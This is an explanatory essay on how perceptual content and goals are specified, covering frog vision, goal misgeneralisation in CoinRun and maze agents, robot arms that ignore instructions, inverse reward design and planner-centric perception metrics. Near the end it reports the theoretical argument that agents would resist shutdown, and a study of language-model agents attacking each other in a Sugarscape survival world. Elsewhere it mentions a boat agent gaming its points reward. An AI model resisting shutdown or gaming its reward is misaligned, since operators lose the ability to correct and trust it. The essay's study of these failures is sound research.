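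Millikan and Neander can agree about the frog's evolutionary history and about how a frog will respond to a pellet rolled past it, so more observations of frogs are unlikely to settle their dispute. Neander's answer is more useful for explaining how the visual system works, because it names something the eye can detect, while Millikan's is more useful for explaining why frogs have that system. An engineer studying a trained agent that follows the wrong cue faces a similar choice between describing what the agent detects and what its training rewarded.

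Some philosophers accept that there may be no single answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats this as a defect in a theory wherever science and common sense would assign one content, whether that is prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Daniel Dennett considers the indeterminacy harmless in such cases. David Papineau thinks it occurs in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. A person who wants food and believes there is some in the fridge will stop going there once they find it empty, because the belief can change while the desire stays the same. In a frog, one signal fills much of the role of both belief and desire, so it is less clear which part of the chain the frog is pursuing.

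## Artificial agents that learn the wrong visual goal

A programmer can specify an artificial agent's goal exactly, which is not possible for a frog's. The agent may still learn to follow a cue that only coincided with the goal during training, much as mayflies follow polarised light onto a road. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to collect a single coin.

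### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could cope with levels they had never seen. The character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and learned to finish the levels reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

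"Get the coin" and "run to the right" had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour either goal. Counting coins doesn't show which goal an agent learned, because an agent that runs right will hit some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was in view behind it.

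The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run to the right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran on through it every time. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and guided the training. Its estimate peaked when the character was just in front of the wall, and adding a coin to the picture made no noticeable difference. The network had therefore learned two different stand-ins for the coin, rightward movement for choosing actions and the wall for estimating reward.

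### A wrong goal, a wrong reward and a failure to see

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it still acts capably in new conditions but earns little of the reward it was trained on, because it appears to pursue a different goal.

The CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that matched exactly what its designers wanted. A badly written reward causes a different problem. Programmers once rewarded a simulated racing boat for points, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. The boat scored well, but the reward didn't match what the programmers wanted.

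An agent may also fail because it can't make sense of what it sees. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), for example, simulated robot arms misjudged where an object was when the camera moved or a lamp cast new shadows. To separate this kind of failure from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid: that it was heading for a particular square, or that it was following fixed reactions to its surroundings. On this test, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for an agent that walked efficiently to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that got lost when its starting point changed.

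The test is practical only in very small worlds, and it can't show whether the CoinRun agent saw the coin. An agent that never needed to distinguish coins from the background might not represent them at all, in which case its wrong goal and its failure to see them would have the same cause.

### Which cue the agent picks

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. Suppose two goals require the same behaviour everywhere in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. If the training process might produce any capable agent that does best in training, it might produce one with the wrong goal. The proof does not show how often this will happen.

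The outcome depends on which features a network learns most readily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring the old colour to the old shape. In a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Here, shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect.

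The preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two objects' scores correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An engineer who knows only an agent's latest reward may therefore miss much of what determines its behaviour.

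### Robots that reach for the old place

The same ambiguity appears in much larger systems. A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations of tasks. This training may use no reward, but the demonstrations can still fit more than one goal.

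Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three such models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, with the instructions deleted. The last column covers the part of LIBERO in which every task takes place in the same scene.

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Success without, same scene for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
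| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

Two of the models could do at least half of the tasks without instructions, because the task was clear from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) reports an even smaller gap on another set of tasks, where a model that never received instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one that did.

*APT* (2026) explains why training permits this. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. If H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the model has seen the image, then

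0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The middle expression measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action. Suppose 99% of the demonstrations in a scene have one instruction and 1% have another. The uncertainty about the instruction is then about 0.08 bits, so a model that ignores it loses at most 0.08 bits per prediction. *APT* adds that models tend to learn to ignore the instruction because that solution is simpler, which is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

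Fang and colleagues then gave the models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the original task in 65.6%. They saw the same problem with a real robot arm, which they trained on 20 demonstrations with the middle cup of three identical ones and one demonstration with each of the other two. When they asked for the left or the right cup, the arm touched the correct one in only two or three of ten trials. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise found that models follow a visual cue rather than the instruction when the two no longer match.

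These results don't show whether the robot failed to find the object or found it and reached elsewhere. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closed. With five of the six models, it almost always closed where the object had been. With the sixth, π0.5, it usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

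They next looked at attention, a measure of how strongly one part of a network draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the part of π0.5 that processed the bottle's name shifted its attention to the new position. This did not happen in the two related models, π0 and π0-FAST.

Attention alone is weak evidence that a network uses what it attends to, so Zhang and colleagues also cut connections in π0.5. In this model, the instruction can affect movement through the image, by marking the named object, or directly. By a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. This fell to 0 when they cut the route through the image and rose to 64 when they cut the direct route. The model was using the object's new position, but the direct route steered the arm towards the old one.

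When every object was in its usual place, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, with no further training, increased the share of moved objects that π0.5 reached, from 22.0% to 52.6%. This did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model barely connected with the right object. The same model can evidently have a wrong goal for one object and fail to identify another.

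### Making the cues come apart

The most direct remedy is to train the agent where the cue and the goal lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level later went for coins wherever they were. The remedy was harder to apply in mazes, where agents kept using location as a cue until Langosco and colleagues spread the target over quite a large region in one corner.

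In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of them before the mouse reliably learned to seek it. In a second task, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and placing them apart in about 1% of levels was enough.

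Rare exceptions have little effect because training optimises the average reward. If the cheese is worth 1 point and lies outside the corner in one level in 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999 points per level. Learning the right goal would raise that average by only 0.001.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore chose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own:

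G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, V is its expected score, and the maximum covers all possible policies π′. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 in most levels and 1 in the exceptional one. A program that looks for high regret will keep returning to that level until the mouse learns to find the cheese. They proved that an agent whose regret is close to the lowest achievable in the worst case will pursue the right goal in any mixture of the levels.

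Real training only approximates this. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels separated the cues, and some worked with fewer. The strongest version succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it needed a program that could calculate the best possible score. In a harder task with keys and chests, a method that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training. All the methods also require levels in which the cues differ and a correct reward in those levels, and a designer who never thought of moving the cheese might provide neither.

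Variety can even make matters worse if each task has its own viewpoints. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a real robot arm on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position. The arm learned to use the camera angle to decide which object to pick up, and when the researchers switched the pairing, it succeeded 20% of the time. Adding a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and removed the reliance on camera angle. In a simulation, they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own, and success under new pairings fell to zero.

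Their formula shows the difference. For two sets of demonstrations that have no tasks or viewpoints in common, the link between task and viewpoint is

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where 0 means that the viewpoint gives no information about the task and 1 means that it identifies the task completely. C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, in bits, and the formula assumes that the two vary independently within each set. With one task and one viewpoint per set, C is 0 and I is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each set, C is 8 and I is 1/3. If each of those tasks had its own viewpoint, there would be just as much variety, but the viewpoint would again identify the task.

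### More goals and more general features

In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, having many goals favoured accurate perception, and other theorems link competence at many goals to knowledge of how the world works. The LIBERO results show a similar but limited benefit. When all tasks shared a scene, models without instructions almost always failed, so a model trained on those tasks had to use the instruction.

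However, π0.5 could meet many goals without looking for the objects, by remembering one location for each goal. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in that same scene, it reached only 24% of those they had moved more than 30 cm. Adding goals separates only the cues that differ between those goals, and it could not separate an object from its location because each object had always been in the same place.

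This also limits how much it helps to strengthen an instruction's effect. Fang and colleagues amplified the difference between the movements a model made with and without its instruction. On new requests in familiar scenes, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the right object from 30.8% to 40.5%. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to moved objects, the average share of objects reached fell from 62.6% to 61.1%, because the instruction itself was directing the arm towards the old place.

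Another approach is to let a network learn general visual features first and add the goal later. Nayebi's mouse model, which was trained without labels, transferred better to a navigation task than one trained to name objects. Robot models that start from pretrained vision show a similar benefit. Fang and colleagues' physical robot arm picked up a cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, though neither object had appeared in its final training. But four of its five failures with the cube came from repeating the behaviour it had learned in that scene.

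Later training can also damage general features. Zhang and colleagues traced π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 back to the same pretrained model, whose attention followed a named object when it moved. π0.5 kept this ability through its robot training, but the other two lost it before any training on the LIBERO tasks. General features can therefore help an agent find the right object, but designers must preserve them and connect them to the goal.

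### Treating the stated reward as evidence

All these measures assume that the designer can supply the right reward or demonstrations when cues that usually occur together no longer do. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) considered a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but forgets about lava, which the robot later meets.

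A robot that takes the reward literally will give lava whatever value the formula happens to produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts the central assumption, a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment. The probability that w is the intended reward is then

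P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where w̃ is the written reward and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ lists what the robot encounters there when it follows the written reward, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the intended reward. β is how reliably the designer chooses well, and Z(w) adjusts for how good the behaviour would have been under the other rewards the designer could have written.

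In one of their experiments, the written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for each dirt square and −0.2 for each grass square. Suppose the robot can reach the target by crossing four squares of dirt and one of lava, or avoid the lava by crossing four squares of dirt and three of grass. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, but the designer might have intended +1, 0 or −1, each equally likely at first.

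| Intended value of lava | Straight across | Around |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The literal robot compares 1.4 with 0.8 and drives across the lava. All three intentions would have led to the same behaviour during training, which had no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about which is correct, and each keeps its probability of 1/3. Uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's decision, because the straight route still averages 1.4. The robot goes around only if it also plans for the worst case, in which the straight route is worth 0.4.

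Suppose the designer had tested the robot on this same map and had to choose between two rewards, one that sent it straight across the lava and one that sent it around. If β is 5, choosing the first would cut the probability that lava was meant to be bad from 33% to about 6%. The same reward is much stronger evidence about lava when the designer has seen what the robot does on this map.

In simulations, robots that combined this inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than literal ones, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

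Worst-case planning can also lose reward. If the unfamiliar terrain had been worth +1, the robot would have gone around it and lost 1.6 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Their method also requires the intended reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates, and it has to solve many planning problems to compare them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the task easier for the designer, who writes a separate reward for each environment. The robot then combines these rewards as evidence about one intended reward.

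The method would not have fixed the original CoinRun agent, because its written reward was already correct and the agent had only learned habits of movement. Armstrong and colleagues came closer to a fix with an agent that compared its training images with unlabelled images from new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person looked at an example of each and picked the coin. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without the person's choice, collected it in 65.42%.

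This resolves an ambiguity with little effort, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also recommend asking the designer follow-up questions. But the algorithm is proprietary, and the test was unusually easy because there were only two candidates and a person could recognise the correct one from a picture.

### Survival as a signal and as an aim

An ecological objective would not by itself have taught the CoinRun agent to seek coins, although it would penalise some errors more than others and add trade-offs between needs. The agent already died when it touched an obstacle, and it learned to avoid obstacles well. If the coin had been food that the agent needed to survive, running to the right would still have kept it alive in every training level. A niche helps to specify a goal only if the goal and its usual cues sometimes occur separately.

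Survival also has a different role in a model of an animal than in a machine that people use. Sokoloski and colleagues rewarded their simulated forager for staying fed because they wanted to explain vision in animals that have to feed themselves. If the forager puts avoiding danger above everything else, that may correctly predict how the animal behaves. A delivery robot with the same aim would put its own survival ahead of its deliveries.

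A delivery robot that earns 1 point for every minute it runs, and nothing for delivering parcels, would lose 600 points if it let its operator switch it off ten hours early for a repair. Rewarding it for deliveries instead is better but doesn't remove the conflict, because it can't deliver its remaining parcels while it is switched off. This is the usual theoretical argument that, for many different goals, an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown. Designers who want a robot to protect itself from damage therefore need to limit that aim, for example by letting an operator's instruction to stop override it.

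*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) examined experimentally how survival-oriented strategies emerged in different models. The researchers placed language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents compete for resources. The agents could move, share, attack one another and reproduce. The researchers believed this was the first systematic experiment of its kind, since earlier discussion of self-preservation in AI had been largely theoretical.

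Behaviour in such a world is hard to interpret because an agent that gathers food or attacks a rival may be trying to survive for its own sake, or may be doing what almost any task there would require. The rules also affect behaviour. Agents in the worlds that Bejjani and colleagues built attacked less when attacks did less damage. The clearest test is an instruction that an agent can carry out only by risking its own death, because the task and survival then favour different actions. Even then, a language model might be imitating how people behave in stories about danger, though the imitation could still do harm if the model controlled a real machine.

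### Judging perception by its consequences for the user

Designers can score a machine's perception by what happens to the people it serves. This keeps what is useful in an ecological objective without giving the machine a life to protect. In a self-driving car, for example, a detector finds objects in the sensor data, and a planner uses them to choose the car's path.

Suppose one detector misses 30 objects in a set of test scenes, all parked cars on the far side of a barrier, and another misses only 10, but two of those are pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The second is more accurate, but passengers and pedestrians would prefer the first. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes scoring detections by how they influence the planner, so a missed pedestrian can count far more than a missed parked car that leaves the path unchanged. When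 people with no special training judged different sets of detections for the same scene, they agreed with this score significantly more often than with standard accuracy measures.

The standard measures matched ordinary judgement less well, even though experts had designed them with care. This is a strong argument for consequence-based tests, but such a test is reliable only if its planner is. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which develops a similar method, warns that the same detections can receive different scores with different planners, so engineers should compare scores only when they come from the same one. If a planner never slowed down for cyclists, the test would not penalise a detector that failed to see them. The paper therefore recommends first checking the planner on benchmarks, in simulation or on real roads.
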